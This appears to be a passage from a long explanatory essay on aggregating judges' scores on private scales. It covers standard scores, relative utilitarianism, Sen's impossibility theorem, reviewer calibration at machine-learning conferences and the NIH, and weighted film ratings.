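Samuel Merrill had proposed the same rule for elections in a 1988 book, in a passage that Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* reproduces. Voters rate each candidate from 0 to 100, officials convert each ballot to standard scores, and the candidate with the highest sum wins. Merrill notes that James Coleman had derived an equivalent procedure in 1982.

Merrill wanted to remove the reward for using only the ends of the scale. His example is a voter who values four candidates at 100, 70, 50 and 0 and thinks that every tie is equally likely. Under a plain sum, the best ballot is 100, 100, 0 and 0, which has an expected value of 4,000 on his index, against 3,533 for the honest ballot. With standard scores, the honest ballot is better, by 97.1 to 80.0. (The index can't be compared between the two systems.)

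Rescaling puts every ballot at the same distance from one that gives every candidate the same score, so voters can't gain by spreading their scores more widely and can choose only a direction. When all ties are equally likely, the best direction is that of the voter's true values. If some ties are likelier than others, the best ballot is no longer exactly honest, but it can still include intermediate scores. The rule also satisfies reinforcement because it still adds up points. Merrill recommended it only for mathematically knowledgeable voters.

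### A judge who hardly cares

Suppose one judge gives three items almost the same score and another strongly prefers one of them.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | 5 | 15 | 5.1 |
| Judge 1, standard scores | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Judge 2, standard scores | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| **Sum of standard scores** | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

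B wins by almost ten points on totals but ties with C on standard scores, range normalisation and rank sums. Converting to standard scores multiplies judge 1's gaps by about 21 and divides judge 2's by almost 5, so a tenth of a point from judge 1 counts as much as ten points from judge 2. Judge 1's effective weight goes from about −0.5% to 50%. If judge 1 had given B a 4.9 instead of a 5, C would have won on standard scores by 0.52 to 0.19.

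If judge 1 had given all three items a 5, there would be no variance to rescale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a row as it is, so B would win. But if judge 1 had given C a 5.0001 instead, the tie would return.

Whether the tie is fair depends on why judge 1 scored the items a tenth of a point apart. If judge 1 only gives scores from 5 to 5.1, the difference may express a strong preference, which rescaling recovers. If judge 1 thinks the items are almost equally good, the tie is hard to defend, because choosing C over B would benefit judge 1 very little and hurt judge 2 a lot. If the difference was a mistake, rescaling multiplies that mistake by 21.

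The philosophers' best reason for giving judges equal say is that it limits the influence of a judge with enormous stakes. A scale from 0 to 10 already does that, since no judge's standard deviation can exceed 5. Dividing by the standard deviation there mostly increases the influence of judges who barely distinguish between items. A panel could cap this increase, but choosing the cap would require deciding what a point is worth, which the rescaling was meant to avoid.

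The problem gets worse when the panel makes several decisions. Suppose judge 1 scores three items 5, 4.9 and 5.1, while judge 2 scores them 0, 10 and 0. With equal variance, the third item wins. In a separate decision about three other items, the judges' scores are swapped, and the third item wins again. The two winners have a total of 5.1 points from each judge, whereas the second item in each decision would have given a total of 14.9. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson similarly argues that variance normalisation and several other methods that avoid comparing theories directly can prescribe a series of choices that is worse according to every theory in which a person has any credence.

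Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have a partial answer. They prefer what they call the *broad* form, which gives every theory equal variance over all the decisions a person might face, rather than within each one. The decisions are weighted by how likely the person thought each was before learning anything about the world. This lets one decision matter more to a theory than another. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a lot to a follower of Kant.

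For a panel, the nearest equivalent to the broad form is to use each judge's whole record. If both judges have a standard deviation of 2.5 over many earlier items, dividing by it turns judge 1's gap of 0.1 points into 0.04 and judge 2's gap of 10 points into 4, so B wins easily. In the pair of decisions above, B wins both times if each judge's six scores are pooled. But a new judge has no record, and an experienced one may have seen unusually similar items. The philosophers admit that the broad form is much harder to use, but say they aim to define the right choice, not to offer a practical procedure.

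### Relative utilitarianism

Economists have a separate literature on range normalisation, which they call *relative utilitarianism* when they apply it to people's preferences, as in Dhillon and Mertens (1999), *Relative Utilitarianism*. The scores in this literature, called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, come from choices between lotteries, not from ratings. A person's favourite option scores 1 and their least favourite 0. If they are indifferent between getting B for certain and a 70% chance of their favourite with a 30% chance of their least favourite, B scores 0.7. These scores show how large one gap between options is compared with another for the same person, but not how much the person cares overall.

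Dhillon and Mertens derived the method from weakened versions of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Their main change was to drop the requirement that the strength of people's preferences make no difference. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, reached the same method from three conditions, for at least three people and four items:

- If society is split into any two groups and both groups, after combining their members' preferences, favour one lottery over another, society favours it too.
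- Swapping people's names changes nothing.
- If everyone regards an item as equivalent to some lottery over other items, it can't affect how society ranks those others.

The published version of this proof, from 1998, has a gap. In *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, Börgers and Choo (2017) disproved the theorem that the first condition makes each person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences. Dhillon had left out a requirement that preferences be varied enough, but the theorem is false even with that requirement, which Börgers and Choo restored with her agreement. They also found that an example in Dhillon and Mertens's article disproves a claim made two pages earlier.

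In a companion paper, Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, gave a simpler proof:

1. Society prefers whatever everyone prefers. By a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, society's utilities must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities.
2. The rate at which society trades off one person's interests against another's depends only on those two people's preferences. Each person's weight can then depend only on that person's own preferences.
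3. Items that everyone regards as equivalent to lotteries over the others don't affect the trade-off. The weights then can't depend on preferences at all.
4. Everyone is treated alike, so the weights are equal.

The proof needs at least three people, no two with identical preferences, and more than six times as many items as people, so a jury of nine would have to judge at least 55 wines. Börgers and Choo say the factor of six is there for purely mathematical reasons. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) has since given a characterisation that works for any numbers of people and items.

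Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, replace conditions 2 to 4 with a single condition: if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too. They measure strength on each person's scale from 0 to 1. They call this a normative judgment, since it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't. They say it is still an open question whether Dhillon's original conditions are enough.

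That judgment is at issue in the case of 5, 5 and 5.1. Relative utilitarianism turns those scores into 0, 0 and 1, however small the gap, and the judge's influence jumps to zero when the gap closes. Börgers and Choo point out that some jump is unavoidable. Graciela Chichilnisky proved that no continuous way of combining such preferences can both treat everyone alike and respect unanimity.

### The impossibility theorem for private scales

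Every method so far has had some awkward property, and impossibility theorems help explain why. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility theorem would still hold if people and society had von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities instead of rankings. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved the conjecture for continuous rules, those in which small changes in people's utilities never make society's jump, and showed that it fails without continuity. Hylland (1980) followed with a comment on their paper. Börgers and Choo describe the results in both papers as stronger versions of a theorem by Amartya Sen.

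Schmeidler and Kalai's rules give society a utility function as well. A panel needs only a ranking, and for that Sen's version is enough, without continuity. It says that with at least three items and any number of judges, who may give any scores they like, the following conditions can hold together only if one judge is a dictator:

- Consistent ranking: the method always produces a complete order without cycles.
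- Unanimity: if every judge scores one item above another, it ranks higher.
- Private scales: the ranking stays the same if any judge's scores are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added, with different numbers for different judges.
- Pairwise independence: the order of two items depends only on the judges' scores for those two.

A dictator is a judge whose preference between any two items always decides their order, whatever the other judges think.

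The proof first shows that, under private scales and pairwise independence, the ranking of two items can depend only on which one each judge prefers, not on how strongly. If a judge gives two items 5 and 5.1, subtracting 5 and multiplying by 100 changes the scores to 0 and 10, and under the private-scales condition this can't change the ranking. This reduces the problem to the one in Arrow's theorem.

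A group of judges is decisive if an item that all its members prefer to another always ranks above it. To be decisive, a group only needs to prevail on one pair when every other judge has the opposite preference. Suppose a group prevails in this way for A over B. Now let its members rank A above B above C, while everyone else puts B above both A and C. Then A ranks above B, and B ranks above C by unanimity, so A ranks above C. The judges outside the group could have put A and C in either order, so the group must be decisive between those two items. The same reasoning extends to every other pair.

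All the judges together are decisive, by unanimity. Now take the smallest decisive group, and suppose it has more than one member. Pick one of them, Anna, and suppose the judges have these preferences:

| Judges | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | A | B | C |
| The rest of the group | C | A | B |
| Everyone else | B | C | A |

Anna's whole group prefers A to B, so A ranks above B. Only the rest of her group prefer C to B. If C ranked above B, those members would be decisive without her, and the group wouldn't be the smallest decisive group. So B ranks at least as high as C, and A ranks above C. But only Anna prefers A to C, so she is decisive alone. The smallest decisive group therefore has one member, who is the dictator.

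Each method in use gives up one of the conditions:

| Method | Condition it gives up | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total or mean of raw scores | private scales | One judge's point has to be worth as much as another's |
| Median of raw scores | private scales | A 7 has to mean the same from every judge |
| Product of scores | private scales, in part | Units can differ, but the zeros have to be real |
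| Standard scores, range normalisation, rank sums | pairwise independence | Rank reversal is possible |
| Majority vote on each pair | consistent ranking | Cycles are possible |

Rescaling afresh for each pair of items also leads to cycles, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show. In their example, translated to ten judges, four judges give A, B and C the scores 0, 1 and 2, three give 2, 0 and 1, and three give 1, 2 and 0. With only two items, any such rescaling amounts to a majority vote, so B beats A and C beats B, each by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. Rescaling once over all three items gives the order C, B, A, with no cycle. This is another reason they prefer the broad form.

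*An Axiomatization of Range Voting with Qualitative Judgement* (Zhao, 2021) describes the shared scale that would justify adding raw scores. All the judges have to know that, on a scale from 0 to 1, 1 means absolutely perfect, 0 means the opposite and 0.5 means no opinion. The plain average is then the only method that meets five conditions, one of which is that two groups of equal size with equally strong opposite opinions of an item cancel out. On this reading, a judge who gives 5, 5 and 5.1 out of 10 has almost no opinion, and B should win by a wide margin. The French voters treated −1 very differently from 0, which suggests that labels alone won't create such a shared scale.

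### Does the list of items matter too much?

The main objection to rescaling is that the result depends on which items are on the list. In Paris, removing one mediocre wine changed the winner. Standard scores change even if someone enters item B twice and both judges give the copy the same score as the original.

| | A | B | B again | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.1 |
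| Judge 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of standard scores | −1.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

C now beats B, though the two had tied before. Judge 2 has two favourites instead of one, so each stands out less, while judge 1's single favourite stands out more. Range normalisation does better than equal variance on this test. B and C still tie under it, because an added item matters only if it becomes some judge's new best or worst. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the three philosophers, compares several normalisations for such effects in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*. In an earlier post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed". He adds that no normalisation is independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying, unless it makes one party a dictator or ignores unanimity.

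One reply is that some dependence on the list is unavoidable if we want to measure strength of preference. Dhillon and Mertens make this point at the start of their article. If all we know is how people choose, we can learn how strongly someone prefers one item to another only by bringing in other items. Under pairwise independence, we cannot use that information. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, goes further and calls it "an unfortunate idea" to impose the condition on any ethical method of combining preferences. He blames this idea on economists' unreflective use of logical positivism.

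This reply justifies using other items in general, but not using whichever ones someone happened to enter. Adding a duplicate gives no information about how strongly judge 2 likes B. A weaker condition, Börgers and Choo's invariance condition, handles some of these cases. It counts an item as irrelevant if everyone regards it as equivalent to a lottery over the others, which is always true of a duplicate. Relative utilitarianism satisfies this condition, but a sum of standard scores doesn't.

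Fixing each judge's mean and standard deviation using an earlier set of items answers the rest of the objection, because adding or removing a current item then can't reverse the order of two others. The choice of the earlier set still affects the ranking, but nobody can change that choice once they know which items are competing.

Another option is to learn more about the judges instead of rescaling their scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that satisfactory social decisions need richer information than rankings. A panel could gather such information by having all the judges score a few common items, or by asking judge 1 whether the tenth of a point mattered.

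## Peer review: each paper scored by a few different reviewers

Peer reviewers score only a few papers in common, because each paper submitted to a scientific conference goes to three or four reviewers and each reviewer reads a handful of papers out of thousands. The main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, rely heavily on the mean of each paper's scores. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, then recommend which papers to accept.

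Differences in reviewers' severity cancel out of the ranking only when every reviewer scores every paper, so they can change the ranking at a conference, where each paper gets only a few reviewers. Suppose four papers have true qualities of 6, 5, 4 and 3, and each is scored by three of four reviewers. Reviewer 1 scores everything 2 points too low, reviewer 4 scores everything 2 points too high, and reviewers 2 and 3 are accurate.

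| Reviewer | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (strict) | 4 | | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | |
| 4 (lenient) | | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| **Total** | 16 | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| **Mean** | 5.33 | 5.67 | 4 | 3 |
| True quality | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

B beats A even though B is the weaker paper and the two reviewers who read both papers preferred A. B wins because A got the strict reviewer and B got the lenient one. If all four reviewers had read both papers, A would have won by 24 to 20.

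### Estimating severity from shared papers

The usual correction starts from an *additive model* of each score:

score = paper's quality + reviewer's severity + error

The severity term is negative for a strict reviewer and positive for a lenient one. In 1940, the statistician R. A. Fisher worked out how to fit such a model for crop trials. The method, least squares, finds the qualities and severities that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

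At the best fit, each paper's quality is the mean of its scores after subtracting its reviewers' severities. Each reviewer's severity is the mean of that reviewer's scores after subtracting the papers' qualities. Each half needs the other, so one way to solve the problem is to guess and alternate:

1. Set every severity to 0. The qualities are then the plain means: 5.33, 5.67, 4 and 3.
2. Compare each reviewer's scores with those means. Reviewer 1 is 1.78 points low on average, reviewer 4 is 1.78 points high, and the other two average out to 0.
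3. Subtract these severities from the scores and take the means again. A now has 5.93 and B has 5.07.

One round puts A ahead, and further rounds converge on the true values. Real scores contain errors, so the fit is never exact.

Least squares can separate a reviewer's strictness from the quality of their batch, which a standard score cannot do. In the student paper competition, two judges ranked the same paper first among those they had read, but one gave its contribution to the field a 9 and the other a 4.5. Other judges also scored the rest of the second judge's batch, and least squares uses their scores to estimate how strict that judge was. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* instead chooses final scores that stay close to the judges' scores and rankings, and also to the gaps between papers scored by the same judge, where that judge's severity cancels out.

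### The linking condition

If we add one point to every paper's quality and subtract one from every reviewer's severity, the model fits the scores just as well. This doesn't affect the ranking, and we usually resolve it by making the severities average 0.

The problem is serious if the reviewers fall into two groups with no paper in common, because then we can make the same shift in one group alone. Suppose two reviewers read only biology papers and give an average of 5, and two others read only physics papers and give an average of 7. The physics papers may be better, or their reviewers may be more lenient, and we can't determine which from these scores.

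You can check for this by drawing a line from each reviewer to every paper they scored. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) shows that least squares has a single solution, apart from the overall level, only if the lines connect all the reviewers. One shared paper is enough to join two groups, but every comparison between the groups then depends on the scores for that paper, including any errors in them.

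Reviewers whose scores also differ in spread need more papers in common. One shared reading is enough to convert between Celsius and Kelvin, which differ only in where they put zero, but Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ in the size of a degree, so converting between them takes two. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for whole conferences. The procedure merges any two reviewers who share at least two papers, treats them as one reviewer who has read everything either of them read, and keeps merging groups that share at least two papers. If the scores contain no errors, they determine the papers' relative qualities if and only if some merged group has read every paper. If none has, the organisers can ask a reviewer from one group to read two papers from another.

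### What a few reviews can tell us about a reviewer

A conference can satisfy the linking condition and still have very little data on each reviewer. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence analyze NeurIPS 2014, which they chaired. They fitted the additive model to about 6,000 scores that 1,474 reviewers gave 1,678 papers, on a scale from 1 to 10. The variance was 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for error. They describe the error as subjective opinion because it includes real differences in what reviewers value.

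Most of the reviewers had about four papers. Even if we knew the true quality of a reviewer's four papers, our estimate of that reviewer's severity would have an error variance of 1.27 ÷ 4, or about 0.32. The severities themselves have a variance of only 0.24, so subtracting the estimate from the reviewer's next score would do slightly more harm than good. In practice we don't know the true qualities, so the estimate would be worse.

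This may be why John Langford, program chair of ICML 2012, wrote that the organisers had tried normalising reviewers and "generally found it significantly harmful".

The remedy is to correct scores by only part of each reviewer's estimated severity. With these variances, the best correction is at most 43% of the estimate, because 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.32) = 0.43. John Platt, who chaired NeurIPS in 2006, and Chris Burges did this by adding a penalty for large severities to the sum of squared errors. The penalty pulls every estimate towards 0, most strongly for reviewers with few papers. The 2013 chairs used a Bayesian extension of this method.

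Cortes and Lawrence used another Bayesian variant in 2014. It treats the qualities, severities and errors as random draws from normal distributions, so only an overall mean and three variances have to be estimated directly. They then removed the estimated severity from each score but kept the reviewer's opinion. The program chairs and area chairs made the final decisions in video calls, so the corrected scores didn't settle the outcome.

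The variances also show how much such a correction could achieve for a paper with three reviews:

| | Error variance of a paper's mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Three reviewers, no correction | 0.50 |
| Three reviewers, every severity known exactly | 0.42 |
| Four reviewers, no correction | 0.38 |

One extra reviewer would have helped more than perfect knowledge of everyone's severity.

Calibration is more promising when each reviewer reads a lot. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes how the Swiss National Science Foundation uses the additive model to rank grant proposals. It simulates that process with ten reviewers who each read 80 of 350 proposals. With 80 proposals per reviewer, the error variance of a severity estimate would be about a twentieth of what it is with four papers. The foundation's method also gives each proposal an expected rank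 with a 50% interval, which shows how uncertain its place is.

Tan and colleagues found a similar contrast between simulated and real reviews. They simulated 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers with very different scales. Each reviewer scored five papers, with some noise. Plain averaging found 39% of the true top tenth, and their calibration method found 80%. They then tested the methods on homework that students at the University of Hamburg graded for each other, using the teaching assistants' average marks as the truth. Averaging picked out the top half with 80.9% precision, and their method did so with 82.2%. Three other calibration methods did worse than averaging. The real graders probably differed much less in scale than the simulated ones.

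### Weighting reviewers by confidence

MacKay and colleagues also ask each reviewer to report an uncertainty with every score, and their method weights each squared error by 1 ÷ uncertainty². A score with an uncertainty of 5 points counts nine times as much as one with an uncertainty of 15.

In their simulation, 15 assessors scored 3,000 items out of 100. With two assessors per item, plain averages were wrong by about 10 points on average. Plain averages needed more than six assessors per item to reduce the error to 6 points, while ordinary least squares needed two or three. Using the stated uncertainties removed about one more point. But the conditions were favourable, since each assessor scored at least 400 items, severities varied as much as the items' true values did, and the reported uncertainties were correct.

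They then tried the method on data from a university's internal grant competition, altered to protect confidentiality. Eleven assessors had scored 43 proposals, two per proposal, and the panel had funded the ten with the highest plain averages. Ordinary least squares would have replaced four of the ten, and the confidence-weighted method five. The assessors' estimated severities ranged from 25 points below average to 18 above.

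It's unclear whether the replacements were improvements. In a Bayesian comparison, the data supported the three methods almost equally, with plain averaging slightly ahead. Even with confidence weighting, the typical uncertainty in a proposal's value was 8 points, so only the top three could be placed in the top ten with reasonable certainty. MacKay and colleagues conclude that the competition needed a better plan for assigning assessors to proposals.

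The method has been used for real marks in a postgraduate module, where the lecturers thought the results were fair. Its main weakness is that reviewers who overstate their confidence get more weight. MacKay and colleagues suggest that confidence may need calibrating too.

### A rule that beats rankings on any scale

Least squares works only if reviewers' scales differ in a simple way. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that keeping only each reviewer's ranking discards useful information, even if a reviewer's 3 could mean anything as long as it is better than their 2.

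Their basic case has two papers and two reviewers. Each reviewer gets one paper at random. A reviewer's score rises with the paper's quality but can otherwise follow any rule, even one chosen by an adversary. Nobody has read both papers, so the rankings contain no comparisons, and a method that uses only rankings has at best a 50% chance of picking the better paper.

Always choosing the paper with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing. If one reviewer scores everything between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, the paper that goes to the lenient reviewer always gets the higher score. Wang and Shah prove that no rule without randomness can beat guessing in every case.

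Their rule usually picks the paper with the higher score, but not always. It picks that paper with probability

½ × (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap)),

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. With no gap the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as the gap grows. Any other function that rises steadily in this way would also work.

The proof compares the two possible assignments. Let A be the better paper, and write r₁(A) for the score that reviewer 1 would give it. A's lead over B is r₁(A) − r₂(B) under one assignment and r₂(A) − r₁(B) under the other. The two leads add up to

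[r₁(A) − r₁(B)] + [r₂(A) − r₂(B)],

which is positive because each reviewer would score A above B. So if A trails under one assignment, it must lead by more under the other. The chance of choosing A rises with its lead, and a lead of some size helps exactly as much as a deficit of the same size hurts. Averaged over the two assignments, the chance is therefore above 50%.

For example, suppose A's quality is 0.8 and B's is 0.3, reviewer 1 reports quality accurately, and reviewer 2 adds 1 point.

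| Who reads A | A's score | B's score | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Reviewer 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 80% |

The average is about 57%.

Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many papers, in which each reviewer scores a random pair. They start with an order that agrees with every reviewer's comparison. If two adjacent papers could swap places without contradicting any reviewer, the randomised rule determines whether they do. If all true orders are equally likely beforehand, this method is more likely to recover the whole order than any method that uses only rankings.

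The rule's guaranteed advantage over guessing can be arbitrarily small. If reviewer 2 added 100 points instead of 1, the chance of choosing A would be about 50.002%. The rule is also less accurate than choosing the higher score when reviewers agree on the scale. In a simulation with accurate reviewers, the rule was right about 62% of the time, while choosing the higher score was always right. With one biased reviewer, the rule was right about 55% of the time, and choosing the higher score did no better than guessing.

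The theorem also requires random assignment, but conferences match papers to reviewers by expertise. A conference would also struggle to explain to authors that it had rejected the higher-scoring paper because of a random draw. The result is most useful as a reply to the claim that scores on unknown scales contain no information beyond a ranking.

### Two committees, the same papers

Conferences can measure the luck in reviewing directly by having two committees judge the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence did this at NeurIPS 2014 with about a tenth of the submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale.

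| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviews. The 2014 estimate is rough because it comes from few accepted papers. The 2021 estimate is firmer, and it suggests that reviewing had not become noisier even though submissions had grown more than fivefold.

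The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common. They agreed more about weak papers, as one committee accepted only about 15% of the papers that the other turned down.

The 2021 disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreed rejections because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the rate would be 26.6%. But many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. The rate fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a pair of decisions as consistent if either committee had marked its own decision as one that could go either way. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have increased disagreement.

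Severity can explain only a little of this, since it was the smallest of the three variances in 2014. The additive model doesn't explain all of it either. It predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between two committees' mean scores, with three reviewers each and severity removed, but the observed correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other during discussion. The model would then count their shared opinion as the paper's quality, though another committee wouldn't share it.

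Cortes and Lawrence point out that agreement between committees wouldn't prove the committees right, because both could favour papers with long reference lists. They checked the 2014 scores against later citations and found no correlation among accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but the scores seem to have been better at identifying weak papers than at ordering strong ones.

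### Percentiles within a committee at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, corrects for the severity of whole committees instead of individual reviewers. A few assigned reviewers read each grant application closely and present it to a committee. After the discussion, every member without a conflict of interest scores the application from 1 (best) to 9. The NIH multiplies the mean by 10 to get an impact score from 10 to 90.

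Within a committee, almost all members score every application that reaches discussion, so differences in their severity mostly cancel out. But most members haven't studied the application closely and rely on what the assigned reviewers say, so their errors are correlated and averaging removes less of them.

Different committees can still use the scale differently. For many types of grant, the NIH therefore converts each impact score to a percentile among the applications that the same committee reviewed in its current round and the two before it:

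percentile = 100 × (rank − 0.5) ÷ number of applications

An application that ranks 12th out of 150 gets a percentile of 100 × 11.5 ÷ 150, or 7.7, which the NIH rounds up to 8. If a committee scores every application more generously, the percentiles stay the same, so its members can't win more money for their field that way.

The conversion assumes that committees receive equally good applications. If one field attracts stronger applicants, a good proposal there gets a worse percentile than it would elsewhere. This is the same batch problem that standard scores have, though it is less severe with 150 applications than with four papers. The additive model could separate a strict committee from a weak batch only if different committees scored some of the same applications.

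### What conferences do now

According to *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), most machine-learning conferences simply average the scores and leave the rest to area chairs. At NeurIPS 2021, senior area chairs' duties included calibrating decisions across area chairs.

In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics. Among papers with a mean score of about 5, the acceptance rate averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest. These are the extremes of many small groups, so luck exaggerates the gap. In 2026 the typical difference between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

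The groups of reviewers for different topics overlap only partly, and the conference has no formal procedure for putting their scores on one scale. The area chairs may be correcting for groups that score strictly, or they may be favouring fashionable topics. Xu and colleagues can't tell which from the scores, and they want conferences to publish acceptance rates by topic and score.

Calibration can also give away information about anonymous reviewers, as Ding, Kamath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*. ICLR publishes its reviews without the reviewers' names. If a conference corrects for severity and accepts a paper with lukewarm reviews, readers can guess that one of its reviewers is known to be strict. Ding and colleagues propose sometimes making the decision as if the papers had gone to different reviewers, which protects anonymity better but leads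 to more wrong decisions. Anonymity also makes calibration hard to study, because outsiders can't see which reviews come from the same person and so can't estimate anyone's severity from the public scores.

The recent paper *From Authors to Reviewers* estimates an overall order from each reviewer's ranking of their own batch, then adjusts the mean scores to fit that order. In simulations modelled on ICML 2023, this improved on plain averages, especially when reviewers differed widely in severity. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) examines reviewers who weigh criteria such as originality and clarity differently. If each review's overall rating were computed from its own criteria scores using the community's usual weights, 16% of accept-or-reject decisions would change. Correcting for severity wouldn't remove the effect of different weights, because a reviewer who cares most about originality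 is strict with some papers and lenient with others.

The scores are also becoming less informative. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, modelled five years of first-round scores, defining a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' opinions have in common. Between 2023 and 2027, the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458, and the estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In their simulations, a rerun with new reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027, compared with 32% under random selection. *The Review Lottery* (2026) gives some support to such simulations, since its own, built from ICLR data, closely matched the disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees in 2021.

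Through 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but fewer papers got clearly high scores, so more were near the cutoff. In 2027 ICLR also reduced its scale from six levels to four, and the average number of reviews per paper fell from about 3.9 to 3.09. These two changes explain most of that year's decline in the simulations. With three reviews on four levels, 21% of the simulated papers had a mean score exactly at the cutoff, and the simulation chose among them at random.

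Discussion doesn't obviously solve the problem. In 2025 the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers conferred, mostly because reviewers with low scores raised them. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the same score changes without any new information about the papers, agreement rose but the accepted list got worse. Real discussion may do better, because replies can correct a reviewer's mistake. But at NeurIPS 2021, where two separate committees allow a fairer test, the correlation between their mean scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

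Raising 2027's average to 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years of reviewers' time. It would increase the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only slightly, from 58.5% to 60.8%.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose that, after an automated check, twenty readers judge a short summary of each paper and only the leading papers get full reviews. They estimate that this would take 87 working years for the 2027 submissions, compared with 188 for the actual first round. But all twenty readers would see the same summary, so an exaggerated one could mislead them all.

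## Online film ratings: ten votes against ten thousand

A conference gives each paper roughly the same number of reviews and decides who writes them. On a film website, one film may get ten votes and another three million, and voters choose which films to rate.

Suppose that three films on such a site, with a scale from 1 to 10, have these scores:

| Votes | Mean | Total | Weighted rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
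| 10 | 9.2 | 92 | 7.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 81,000 | 7.31 |
| 100,000 | 6.5 | 650,000 | 6.60 |

Each column has a different winner. The total favours the film with the most votes, because even a low rating adds points. If all 100,000 voters had given the last film a 1, it would still have had the highest total. The mean ignores the number of votes, so ten enthusiasts can put a film at the top. This seems to happen on IMDb. *What ratings do people give films?*, an analysis of data from that large film database, found that the films with the highest averages have relatively few votes, possibly from family, friends and colleagues.

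The weighted rating is a compromise. It adds 25,000 imaginary votes of 7 to each film before taking the mean:

weighted rating = (vR + mC) ÷ (v + m),

where v is the film's number of votes, R is their mean, m is the number of imaginary votes and C is the score they give.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula estimates a film's true mean, the average it would get from an enormous number of similar voters. Before anyone has voted, all we know is that it's a film, so the best guess is the average film's score, C. Suppose films' true means vary around C with variance τ², and individual votes vary around a film's true mean with variance σ². The mean of v independent votes then has an error variance of σ²/v. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate weights each piece of information by 1 divided by its variance:

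(R × v/σ² + C × 1/τ²) ÷ (v/σ² + 1/τ²).

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ² gives the weighted rating, with m = σ²/τ². Statisticians call this method *shrinkage* because it pulls each film's mean towards the overall average. The same reasoning led to the advice to correct for only part of a NeurIPS reviewer's estimated severity.

So on this derivation m isn't a free choice. If votes on one film have a standard deviation of 2 points and films' true means have a standard deviation of 1, m is 4. To justify an m of 25,000, the true means would need a standard deviation of about 0.013 points, so that almost all films were equally good. These are the three films' weighted ratings for several values of m, with C at 7:

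| Imaginary votes (m) | 10 votes | 10,000 votes | 100,000 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.20 | 8.10 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 8.57 | 8.10 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 7.20 | 8.09 | 6.50 |
| 25,000 | 7.00 | 7.31 | 6.60 |

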